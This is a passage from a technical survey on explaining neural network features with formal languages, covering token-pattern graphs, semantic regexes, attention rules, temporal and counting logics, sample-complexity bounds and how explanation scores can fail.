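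Free text is more expressive than any formal language, because a writer can state any formula in English. But it has no fixed semantics, so two readers may disagree about whether a text matches a label, and no program can prove that two labels are equivalent.

Free-text labels can also miss simple patterns. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) compared labels from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, with the texts that most activated each feature. One feature fired on "gu" at the start of unrelated words, such as "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". Its label, "Gu followed by letters or syllables", is nearly right but also fits "argument", where "gu" is in the middle of the word. Another feature was always most active on the word "forever". Its label, "lasting, enduring, eternal states", would lead a reader to expect it to also fire on "permanent".

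Meng and colleagues trained a language model to describe features from their directions, without example texts, and it returned descriptions such as "gu- prefix" and "forever". These descriptions are still free text, and they can also be too broad. The model described a feature that was always most active on "lively" as "lively atmosphere". Meng and colleagues selected these cases, so the examples are not evidence of how often labels are wrong.

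A feature labelled as an abstract ability may respond to a much simpler pattern. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that a feature represents reasoning. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into ordinary text. This alone activated between 45% and 90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

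Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that feature labels tend to be broad because they summarise whatever text surrounds the activations. The labels also omit a feature's effects. For example, a feature may change which earlier tokens the next layer uses, without corresponding to any recognisable word.

### Token-pattern graphs

An early alternative to free text used exact tokens. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, described each neuron by a set of short token patterns, which they drew as a graph. The grammar is

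$$G ::= P \mid G \text{ OR } G, \qquad P ::= a \mid a\,P \mid {*}\,P,$$

where $a$ can be any token and $*$ matches exactly one token of any kind. The last token of a pattern is the one on which the neuron fires. One neuron, for instance, fires on "except" after words such as "everyone", so "everyone except" is one of its patterns. Each pattern also has a stored activation, so a graph can predict how strongly the neuron fires as well as whether it does.

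The method builds a graph from texts that strongly activate the neuron:

1. Find the token with the highest activation. Starting from that token alone, add earlier tokens one by one until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text.
2. Replace each remaining token with a blank and measure how much the activation falls. Tokens that make little difference become wildcards.
3. Use a second language model, DistilBERT, to suggest substitutes for the important tokens, and keep those that preserve at least half of the activation.
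4. Merge the resulting patterns into a graph.

Foote and colleagues applied this method to all 18,432 neurons of a small six-layer model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics card. For each neuron, they built the graph from ten texts and scored it on ten others by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a single neuron, IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), so an F1 of 0.68 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.52. They compared the graphs with two lookup tables, one that ignores context and one that requires an exact match of the preceding five tokens.

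| Layer | Graph | Lookup without context | Lookup with five tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs did better than both tables in every layer, but Foote and colleagues did not compare them with free-text labels. They attribute the decline in later layers to neurons that respond to abstract concepts, which many different tokens can express.

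A program can search graphs more easily than free text. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs in which the same token appeared both as context and as the token that activates the neuron, and found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences of the form "ab…ab". The graph for this neuron lists only tokens from the examples, because the grammar cannot express "the same token as before". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, listing every possible pair would take 2.5 billion patterns.

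### Semantic regexes

Semantic regexes add categories of words to token patterns. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and kept adding constructors until they could describe every feature they had examined. In simplified notation, the grammar is

$$E ::= \text{symbol}(X) \mid \text{lexeme}(X) \mid \text{field}(X) \mid E\,E \mid (E \text{ OR } E) \mid E? \mid \text{context}(X, E).$$

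A symbol matches an exact string. A lexeme also matches other forms of the word, so lexeme(color) matches "colors" and "coloring". field(color) matches words such as "red" and "blue". Two expressions written side by side match text in which the second directly follows the first, and a question mark makes an expression optional. A context limits an expression to texts on a given subject. In the original notation, the feature for times before "p.m." is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

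The language of semantic regexes has no constructor for absence, counting, or a gap of arbitrary length between two tokens. Its fields and contexts also depend on a reader's judgement. It doesn't define which words belong to field(musician), for example, so it has a formal structure but only partly fixed semantics.

Boggust and colleagues generated semantic regexes by prompting a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than developing a search algorithm. The prompt contained a short definition of the semantic regex language and ten texts that strongly activated the feature. They compared the results with those of two free-text methods that used the same model. One used five texts with an activation for each token, and the other used 20 texts with the activating tokens marked. They tested 100 features per layer from three sets of sparse-autoencoder features, one for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B.

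GPT-4o-mini also judged the descriptions on six metrics. Some measured whether text written to match a description activated the feature, and others measured whether the description matched texts already known to activate it. Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as free text. Their statistical test, with a 5% margin, established this for five of the 18 combinations of metric and feature set. Semantic regexes were significantly better than the five-text method in nine combinations.

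The advantages in length and consistency are clearer. The median semantic regex was 41 characters long, compared with 55 for the five-text method and 139 for the 20-text one. When Boggust and colleagues repeatedly described the same feature from different samples of text, they got identical semantic regexes 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two free-text methods. Identical descriptions make it easier to spot features that do the same thing.

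In another experiment, 24 AI experts read descriptions of 12 features and wrote phrases that should activate each feature, and one that should narrowly fail to. For nine of the 12 features, participants told the two kinds of phrase apart at least as well with semantic regexes as with free text. The free-text label for the "expected to" feature mentioned anticipation of future events, and one participant wrongly thought that a sentence quoting the phrase would not activate the feature. But the semantic regex `[:field days of the week:]` led people to write single words such as "Monday", which barely activated a feature that responds to days within full sentences.

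### Rules for attention features

Token graphs and semantic regexes both start from texts that activate a feature, and such texts seldom show what would stop it from firing. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules from the network's weights instead. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions. At position $t$, a head assigns each position $i$ up to $t$ a weight $a_{t,i}$, and these weights add up to 1. Before the final cut-off at zero, the activation of an output feature is

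$$\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_j f_j(x_i)\, v_j,$$

where $f_j(x_i)$ is the activation of input feature $j$ at position $i$. The value score $v_j$ is positive if feature $j$ promotes the output feature and negative if it suppresses it. The weight $a_{t,i}$ depends on attention scores for pairs of features, one active at the current position (the query) and one at position $i$ (the key).

This leads to three kinds of rules:

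- A skip-gram rule, "[k] … [q] → u", means that output feature u fires when q is active at the current token and k was active at any point before. An example is "[If] … [then]".
- An absence rule, "[k] … [q] ↛ u", means that the same combination suppresses u.
- A counting rule arises when promoting and suppressing inputs compete, or when an input has to occur several times.

Suppose a head attends equally to every occurrence of A and B and to nothing else, and that A has a value score of 1 and B has a value score of −1. After $m$ occurrences of A and $n$ of B, the output is $(m-n)/(m+n)$. The output is positive, and the feature fires, exactly when A has occurred more often than B.

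The web-address feature depends partly on which tokens are absent. Its main rule is "[://] … [com]", and "://" has a value score of 0.119. The token "twitter" has a value score of −0.007 but a higher attention score than "://". Since the attention weights add up to 1, attention to "twitter" leaves less for "://", and the feature stays inactive. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably label it "end of a web address".

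In GPT-2 Small, there are about 600 million possible pairs of key and query features. To find the important ones, Friedman and colleagues take the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They then rank these 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating how much each pair affects the output on sample texts. They describe a feature as an OR of the highest-ranked skip-gram rules.

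Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, but that features in later layers need more rules and get lower F1 scores. An OR of 100 rules is also long for a person to read. Their test probably overstates precision, because it compared the texts with the highest activations to random texts, which seldom resemble them. They did not compare the rules with free-text labels.

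The study's figures for the share of features with an absence rule range from over a quarter to a majority. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding the suppressing token to the start of texts that activated a feature, and each added copy lowered the activation further. They found only a few features with counting rules, including the "games" feature.

### Comparing and finding patterns

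Regular expressions, which programmers use to search text, combine tokens using sequencing, OR and a star that allows any number of repetitions. Checking whether one matches a text is fast, but deciding whether two match the same strings is hard (PSPACE-complete).

Deciding whether two regular expressions without the star match the same strings is co-NP-complete. It is in co-NP because a string that only one of the expressions matches is a short proof that they differ. It is co-NP-hard because we can use it to check whether a logical formula is always true. For example, we can write the values of three variables p, q and r as a string of three binary digits, so that "p AND NOT r" becomes the pattern 1(0 OR 1)0. If we translate each part of an OR of such formulas this way, the combined pattern matches every string of three binary digits exactly when the whole formula is always true. Semantic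 regexes that use only symbols, OR and the question mark also have no star.

A deterministic finite automaton reads one token at a time and moves among a fixed number of states. Two automata can be compared in polynomial time, but an automaton can be much larger than an equivalent regular expression. To check whether the token nine places back was "if", an automaton must track which of the last ten tokens were "if", which takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, states.

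As with Boolean formulas, finding a pattern that fits the examples is easy without a size limit, but finding the smallest one is hard. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) cites earlier proofs that finding a pattern within a given size limit is NP-complete for both automata and regular expressions. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) cites a stronger result for automata, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a size within a polynomial factor of the smallest unless P equals NP.

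Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences with operators such as X ("at the next position"), F ("here or at some later position") and G ("here and at all later positions"). If we read a text backwards from the current token, "then AND F If" is the skip-gram rule "[If] … [then]", and "b AND X X a" is the token pattern "a * b".

Mascle and colleagues examined every combination of X, F, G, AND and OR, without NOT. For a fixed vocabulary, finding a smallest formula takes polynomial time unless the language contains X with AND, X with OR, F with AND, or G with OR. With any of these pairs, the problem is NP-complete, even for a vocabulary of two or three tokens. The smallest token patterns and skip-grams are therefore hard to find in the worst case. For X with AND alone, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a formula at most three times as long as the shortest one.

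F with OR also becomes NP-complete if the vocabulary is part of the input and so can be large. It is then hard even to find the shortest list of words such that every positive text contains at least one of them. The proof again uses the hitting set problem. For example, the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4} become the positive texts "$a_1\ b\ a_3\ b$" and "$b\ a_2\ b\ a_4$", and the negative text is "$b\ b\ b\ b$". The formula "F($a_1$ OR $a_4$)" fits because {1, 4} contains a member of each set.

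Mascle and colleagues also bound the number of formulas of size up to $k$ by $(4|\Sigma|+20)^k$, where $\Sigma$ is the vocabulary. For $k = 5$, the bound is about 34 million with three tokens and about $3 \times 10^{26}$ with 50,000.

Bordais and colleagues found that limiting the number of operators that join two expressions, such as AND and OR, makes LTL learning easier. The problem is NP-complete if a formula can contain any number of these operators, but if the number is fixed in advance, it can be solved in polynomial time with logarithmic memory. Their inputs are infinite repeating sequences in which each position can have several labels.

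The same limit does not help in CTL, a temporal logic for branching structures, if the language includes X. Similarly, fitting in description logics is NP-hard even with "some" as the only constructor. A position in a text has only one next position, but an individual in a scene can have many links.

### Counting and the expressive power of transformers

A regular expression can require at least three occurrences of "games", but it cannot express "more opening brackets than closing ones" for texts of unlimited length. The difference between the two counts can be arbitrarily large, and a finite automaton has too few states to track it. SROIQ has the same limitation because its "at least $n$" restrictions compare a count with a fixed number.

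Formulas in the logic C-RASP can count the positions so far where a condition holds, then add, subtract and compare these counts (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, 2026). For example, $\#a - \#b > 0$ means "more a's than b's". Brackets match and nest at most four deep if $\#\text{open} - \#\text{close}$ stays between 0 and 4 throughout and ends at 0. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) shows that letting a count depend on the current token, as in "how often this token has occurred so far", does not make the logic more expressive.

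C-RASP has the same expressive power as an idealised transformer with fixed precision outside attention. This is relevant to features because a feature with a threshold is a yes-or-no output of the layers that compute it. Some features could therefore have counting explanations that cannot be written as regular expressions.

However, some regular expressions have no equivalent in C-RASP. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives two simple patterns that even an extended version cannot express, "the number of a's is even" and "the most recent token other than e is b". C-RASP is also limited to adding and subtracting counts. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) shows that transformers can express conditions with powers of counts, such as "the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's", and reports experiments in which transformers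 learned such conditions efficiently.

If a language can compare counts, there is no general method for checking explanations written in it. Yang and colleagues proved that no program can always decide whether any text satisfies a C-RASP formula, even if counts are nested only two deep. Their proof converts a polynomial equation into a formula, representing the value of each variable by the number of times a token occurs. Some text satisfies the formula exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no program can always decide whether such a solution exists. So no program can always decide whether two counting explanations are equivalent. There is also no computable limit on how long a text must be to reveal a difference between two formulas of a given size.

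Real models process texts of limited length with limited precision, so these problems become decidable, though not necessarily easy. For texts of up to 1,000 tokens, an automaton with 2,001 states can track the difference between two counts, while the equivalent C-RASP formula has only a few symbols. Yang and colleagues also show that transformers with fixed precision throughout correspond to a fragment of C-RASP that compares counts only with fixed numbers. If two formulas in this fragment are not equivalent, they disagree on some text of at most exponential length.

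Even when an exact explanation without unlimited counting exists, it may be too long to use. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers in which each head attends to a single position. For some of these, the smallest equivalent LTL formula is exponentially larger than the transformer, and the smallest equivalent automaton is doubly exponentially larger. Deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. The proofs rely on specially constructed transformers that count up to doubly exponential numbers, so explanations of features in trained models may be much shorter.

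## How the choice of language biases the answer

### Why a search needs a bias

Suppose a vocabulary has only three labels, "person", "bicycle" and "helmet", so an image can have any of eight combinations of labels. If the probing dataset contains five of these combinations, a formula that fits the data can still make any prediction about the other three. There are 2³ = 8 such formulas, not counting different ways of writing the same one. For each missing combination, four predict that the feature fires and four predict that it doesn't, and the data give no reason to prefer either prediction.

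A method that returns a single formula therefore needs a bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). Bias in this sense is not a defect, because a method without it could not predict anything about new inputs.

Methods for explaining features get their bias from three sources:

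- The constructors determine how the method can combine names.
- The vocabulary determines which names it can use.
- The search determines which of the allowed expressions it returns, such as the shortest or the one with the highest IoU.

Restricting a language's constructors can be enough to determine the answer. Three examples singled out "a bicycle that contains a battery" in EL, but in ALC other expressions fitted them too. The restriction only helps if the feature has an explanation in EL. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warned that a fixed, inappropriate language can make a concept impossible to describe and therefore impossible to learn, and proposed a framework for extending the language automatically.

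Adding a name to the vocabulary can change the possible answers even if the name applies to nothing in the data. In *On the Power and Limitations of Examples for Description Logic Concepts*, ten Cate and colleagues consider a language that has AND, OR and "some", and whose only names are A and *R*. They give one positive and one negative example that only "related by *R* to some A" fits. If we add the name B, "related by *R* to something that is A or B" also fits, although nothing in the examples is a B. Similarly, a search could return "contains a bicycle or a motorcycle" for a dataset without motorcycles, and the extra label would not lower the IoU.

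When two formulas fit the data equally well, search rules often decide which one is reported. If labels A and B never occur together in the data, "A AND NOT B" covers the same locations as A, and La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm ignores the longer formula. This keeps explanations short, but the two formulas make different predictions about a new image where A and B overlap.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, recommends that researchers report which explanations their method could have returned. Readers can then treat the restriction to those explanations as an assumption instead of a finding.

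### Higher scores from larger languages

The best achievable IoU never falls when we add constructors or names to a language, or allow longer formulas, because the previous best expression is still available. The rise in IoU that Mu and Andreas found with longer formulas is therefore weak evidence that those formulas describe the units better. IoU would also rise somewhat for a feature that fires at random.

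A large language can easily fit noise. Suppose we toss a coin for each of 20 images to decide whether an imaginary feature fires. Any given formula matches all 20 results with a probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The chance that any of 1,198 single labels matches is at most about one in 900. But there are 15.4 billion ways to write a formula of up to three labels, so the expected number of matches is about 14,700. Many of these are different ways of writing the same formula, and none of them explains anything, because the results were random.

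The position paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of tests, found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. For 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier predicted this from the activations with some success. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss as chance, because even a random network passes on information about its input.

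Researchers can check for such results by running the same search in the same language on activations that have no learned meaning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that compares the real result with those from $B$ randomised networks. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 networks are enough to reach the 5% level.

A baseline made by shuffling activations can be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve differential equations, whose activations vary smoothly over a grid of points in space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across the grid destroys this smoothness, and every concept then passed the test easily. The study instead used five untrained networks with the same architecture, and networks trained on other equations. A result had to exceed the 95th percentile of these networks' results.

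The same problem would affect image channels, because both activations and labelled objects form connected patches. A baseline that shuffles single pixels would replace the patches with scattered dots, which rarely match any object well. Swapping whole activation maps between images would preserve the patches and break their connection to the image content. Comparing with untrained networks instead tests whether the match depends on training.

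*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* provides a baseline for logical formulas. The formulas it finds for untrained networks are lists of colours, which it calls "default labels". Knowing these labels helps researchers recognise formulas they should not trust. We would also need to measure how IoU changes with formula length in untrained networks to judge how much of the increase in trained networks reflects what they have learned.

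### How many examples are enough

Suppose a search considers $H$ formulas and returns one that fits $m$ random examples exactly. We want this formula, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs.

A formula that is wrong more often than this gets a single random example right with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$. The probability that it gets all $m$ right is therefore below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $H$ such formulas, so the probability that any of them fits is at most $He^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

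$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln H + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The table uses an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a failure probability of $\delta = 0.05$, 1,198 labels and three connectives, with La Rosa and Gilpin's formula for $H$.

| Maximum number of labels | Number of formulas | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,198 | 101 |
| 3 | 1.54 × 10¹⁰ | 265 |
| 10 | 1.15 × 10³⁵ | 838 |

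Each additional label multiplies the number of formulas by about 3,600 but raises the bound by only about 82 examples, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $H$.

A larger vocabulary can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a feature fires for animals, and a dataset with 672 labels has separate labels for five kinds of animal but none for "animal". The search must allow formulas with five labels, which requires 400 examples. If a concept hierarchy expands the vocabulary to 1,177 labels, including "animal", single labels are sufficient and 101 examples are enough.

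The bound makes several assumptions:

- The returned formula fits every example.
- The examples are independent of each other.
- New inputs come from the same source as the examples.
- The researchers choose the language before they see the data.

Pixels from the same photograph are not independent examples, because if one shows part of a bus, its neighbours probably do too. A channel with a 7 × 7 grid also produces only 49 values per image, and interpolation fills in the rest. Ten thousand pixels from one photograph therefore provide far less evidence than one pixel from each of ten thousand photographs.

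An error of 0.1 is also far too large for a feature that fires at 0.5% of locations, because a formula that is false everywhere has an error of only 0.005. If we require an error of 0.0005 instead, a search with up to three labels needs about 53,000 independent examples.

Real neurons also violate the assumption of an exact fit, because their best formulas often have an IoU below 0.1. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a bound for imperfect explanations. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the measured IoU of every formula is within

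$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2H/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, where $n$ is the number of examples at which the feature fires or the formula is true. The true IoU of the formula with the highest measured score is then at most $2r$ below the best possible.

For formulas with up to three labels, this bound requires $n$ to be about 543,000 to guarantee a result within 0.01 of the best IoU. If the feature fires at 0.5% of locations and the formula covers few others, that takes about 109 million independent locations. Annotated datasets usually have only tens of thousands of images. The real requirement is probably lower, because the bound is loose when IoU is close to zero and, as Yan and colleagues note, ignores how concepts are related. Still, a small difference in score is weak grounds for choosing one formula over another.

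Yan and colleagues state that most existing methods, including Network Dissection, meet their assumption of independent examples. The assumption is plausible for whole images, but Network Dissection calculates IoU over pixels.

### Which fitting expressions generalise

A description logic has infinitely many expressions, so we cannot use the simple bound unless we limit their size. Computer scientists usually study such cases with probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which assumes that an unknown target expression determines which examples are positive. A learning algorithm is sample-efficient if the number of examples it needs grows at most polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, and the sizes of the vocabulary, the examples and the target.

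In *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*, ten Cate and colleagues prove that bounded fitting, which returns a smallest fitting expression, is sample-efficient in any description logic, with or without an ontology. For a target of size $k$ and a vocabulary $\Sigma$, it needs

$$O\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}\,\log|\Sigma|\; k\right)$$

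examples. The target itself fits the examples, so the smallest fit is never larger than the target. Only expressions up to that size can be returned, even though the algorithm does not know the limit in advance. An algorithm can also generalise well if its answers are somewhat larger than the smallest fit.

Some other choices seem just as natural but lack this guarantee:

- A most specific fit includes as many conditions as the positive examples allow. If every picture of a cyclist happens to contain a tree, it requires a tree.
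- A most general fit excludes only what it must to reject the negative examples.
- A shallowest fit has the least nesting of "some" and "all".

Ten Cate and colleagues prove that algorithms that always return a most specific fit, or always return a most general fit, are not sample-efficient in EL. Funk and colleagues extend this to all parts of ALC that have "some" or "all" together with AND or OR, with two exceptions. The exceptions are the language with only "some" and OR, where bounded fitting returns a most specific fit, and the language with only "all" and AND, where it returns a most general fit. Such fits can therefore generalise well in these two languages.

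The proof for shallowest fits uses three roles, *r*, *s* and *t*. Consider every possible sequence of 30 steps in which each step is either *r* or *s*. For each sequence, we build a positive and a negative example, both of which have a path that follows the sequence. The positive example also has a chain of 31 *t*-links from the same starting point, while the negative example has a chain of 30. The target expression is "a chain of 31 *t*-links starts here". (In the proof as Funk and colleagues print it, the negative examples have no *t*-links, but then "has a *t*-link" would separate them from the positive ones. The shorter chain fixes this.)

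Suppose we draw 1,000 of these examples at random. There are more than a billion sequences, so the chance that any sequence comes up twice is less than 0.05%. If no sequence repeats, we can fit the data by joining the sequences of the positive examples with OR. The resulting expression has a nesting depth of 30, one less than the target, so an algorithm that returns a shallowest fitting expression will return one with a depth of at most 30.

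Such an expression depends only on what is within 30 links of the starting point. Up to that distance, the positive and negative examples for each sequence are identical, so the expression must be wrong about one of them, which gives it an error of 50%. More examples do not solve the problem in general, because each additional step doubles the number of sequences.

Choosing the smallest fit avoids this error. The target has size 32, and fewer than 2¹¹¹ ALC expressions over these roles have that size or less. An expression of depth at most 30 has a 1/2 chance of classifying each random example correctly, so it fits all 1,000 with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The smallest fit is therefore almost certainly deeper than 30. Within this size limit, the only deeper expressions are chains of 31 "some" and "all" constructors. Any such chain that fits the data and distinguishes the two examples for a sequence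 agrees with the target on all the others.

Small details of a search can determine whether it generalises. Ten Cate and colleagues compare two refinement operators for EL. One turns an expression into all more specific ones up to about twice its size. The other keeps only those with no expression strictly between them and the original. In a search that explores all candidates round by round, the first operator gives a sample-efficient algorithm, but the second does not, because its search returns a most general fit whenever one exists.

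Sample efficiency does not guarantee a short running time. Funk and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no part of ALC with "some" or "all" has a fast PAC learning algorithm. If the language lacks AND or OR, such an algorithm would imply that randomised programs can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. If the language has both, it could break RSA encryption in polynomial time.

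This is consistent with the polynomial-time test for whether a fit exists in languages with both AND and OR, because a fit that only lists the examples may be useless for new inputs.

### Accuracy in experiments

Ten Cate and colleagues also tested how well EL expressions generalise on data from YAGO. They compared SPELL, their bounded fitting program, with ELTL, DL-Learner's algorithm for EL. Median accuracies across 20 experiments were 0.80 for SPELL and 0.77 for ELTL with five training examples, 0.97 and 0.96 with 40, and 0.98 for both with 75.

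ELTL has no proven guarantee, but ten Cate and colleagues suggest it does well because some of its search rules favour short expressions. The theorems show that some sets of examples mislead certain algorithms, but such sets may be rare in practice.

Funk and colleagues ran a harder test on six standard datasets, where an exact fit may not exist. They gave each program five minutes and used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and, for each part, tests an expression learned from the other nine. The table shows the mean accuracy and standard deviation for their SAT-based program and for EvoLearner, the evolutionary algorithm.

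| Dataset | EvoLearner | SAT-based program |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 0.53 ± 0.18 | 0.55 ± 0.20 |
| Hepatitis | 0.58 ± 0.01 | 0.58 ± 0.01 |
| Lymphography | 0.81 ± 0.12 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| Mammographic | 0.46 ± 0.00 | 0.77 ± 0.05 |
| Mutagenesis | 0.78 ± 0.18 | 0.81 ± 0.26 |
| Nctrer | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.07 |

The two programs differ clearly only on Mammographic. Funk and colleagues report that CELOE and SParCEL were less accurate in general.

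The programs also returned expressions of very different lengths. Average lengths ranged from 4 to 12 for the SAT-based program, 2 to 11 for CELOE, 2 to 20 for EvoLearner and 65 to 860 for SParCEL. Funk and colleagues suggest that length may explain SParCEL's lower accuracy, since long expressions can fit accidental details of the training data. The experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because the programs also search in different ways.

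Short expressions can be inaccurate too. On Mammographic, EvoLearner's expressions averaged only 1.7 in length, and their accuracy barely varied between the ten parts. This would happen if EvoLearner mostly returned expressions that are true of nearly everything, like the "Thing" results in the agricultural study.

The guarantee for smallest fits does not directly cover this experiment, because the approximate version of the SAT-based program selects a longer expression if it is slightly more accurate on the training data.

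### Changing the images and the vocabulary

The guarantees also assume that new inputs resemble the probing dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested the effect of changing this dataset. They applied Network Dissection to a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, once with 19,733 annotated images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. The table shows examples, with the IoU of each label.

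| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

Some pairs of labels from the two datasets for the same neuron differ only in wording, such as "autobus" and "bus", but others would give a reader completely different ideas of what the neuron detects. Both datasets are part of Broden, so a researcher who combined them would see only one label for each neuron and might not notice the disagreement.

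Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether these neurons might respond to several concepts. They found that the label from one dataset usually had an IoU below 0.04 on the other, which is too low for Network Dissection to count as a match. But a low IoU does not rule this out, because IoU depends on how common a concept is.

Suppose a neuron fires at half of all horse locations, half of all pool table locations and nowhere else. One dataset has 1,000 horse locations and 40 pool table locations, so the neuron fires at 520. The IoU is 500/1,020, or 0.49, for "horse" and 20/540, or 0.037, for "pool table". If another dataset has the opposite counts, the scores swap, and the best single-concept label changes even though the neuron behaves the same way. "Horse OR pool table" has an IoU of 0.5 in both datasets, so in this case a more expressive language makes the explanation less dependent on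 the data.

A concept can be much more common in one dataset than in another. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. The usual activation threshold also changes with the dataset, because researchers set it so that a neuron fires at a fixed share of locations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* found that lowering the threshold makes some categories of label more common and others less common.

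The comparison of neuron labels changes both the images and the vocabulary. Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the concepts fixed. For each of 32 concepts found in both datasets, they trained one classifier per dataset to recognise the concept from the network's activations, which gave two directions per concept. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Most of the classifiers still recognised their concepts reasonably well.

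Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with images similar to its training data and limiting the vocabulary to concepts that are easy to learn. Using activations from a separate network, they found that many concepts were harder to recognise than the scenes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. If a network can recognise bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it may not be using bathtubs to do so. However, a concept that is hard for one network to learn may be easier for another.

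Yan and colleagues measured how much labels vary when the data come from the same source. They resampled the probing images 100 times with replacement and relabelled each neuron of a ResNet-50 each time. For each neuron, their method returns a set of the most frequent labels, which together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, which were more varied and abstract and included "fostering" and "bibliographic". The two methods differ in both vocabulary and scoring, so the experiment does not separate the effect of vocabulary from that of scoring.

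The method of Yan and colleagues also guarantees that the returned labels include the best one, provided that the best label is in the vocabulary and scores higher than all others by a fixed margin. For logical formulas, the gap between the top two scores is often tiny or zero, as with the two formulas about ball pits and dining rooms. Resampling also cannot show how labels would change with a different collection of images. For example, if the original dataset has no horses, none of the 100 samples will have any.

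## Checking that an explanation holds

Researchers can check an explanation such as "(table OR chair) AND dining room" at three levels:

- Agreement on the search data measures how well the expression summarises the inputs that the search used to find it. The language only has to allow a program to evaluate the expression on annotated inputs.
- Prediction on new inputs gives an estimate of how often the expression is wrong on inputs of a certain kind. Someone, or some program, has to decide whether the expression is true of each new input, so its names must be clear.
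- Proof for every possible input rules out exceptions entirely. Both the feature and the expression must have an exact mathematical definition in terms of the network's input.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend finding and evaluating explanations on separate data, because a search can fit accidental details of the data it was run on. The tests of ECII's labels on images from Google were at the second level.

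### Scores that miss errors

Even on new inputs, a score can overlook errors in an explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by damaging a correct explanation in two ways. One test removed half of the explanation's labels at random, making it too narrow, and the other added wrong labels, making it too broad. A reliable score should fall clearly in both cases. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve) passed both tests.

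The mean activation difference can stay high when an explanation misses many of the inputs that activate a feature. This score is the average activation where the explanation is true minus the average where it is false. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on ten of 1,000 inputs and 0 on the rest. An explanation that is true on exactly those ten inputs scores 1. If the explanation is true on only five of them, the average is still 1 where it is true and rises to only 5/995 where it is false, so the score is about 0.995. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

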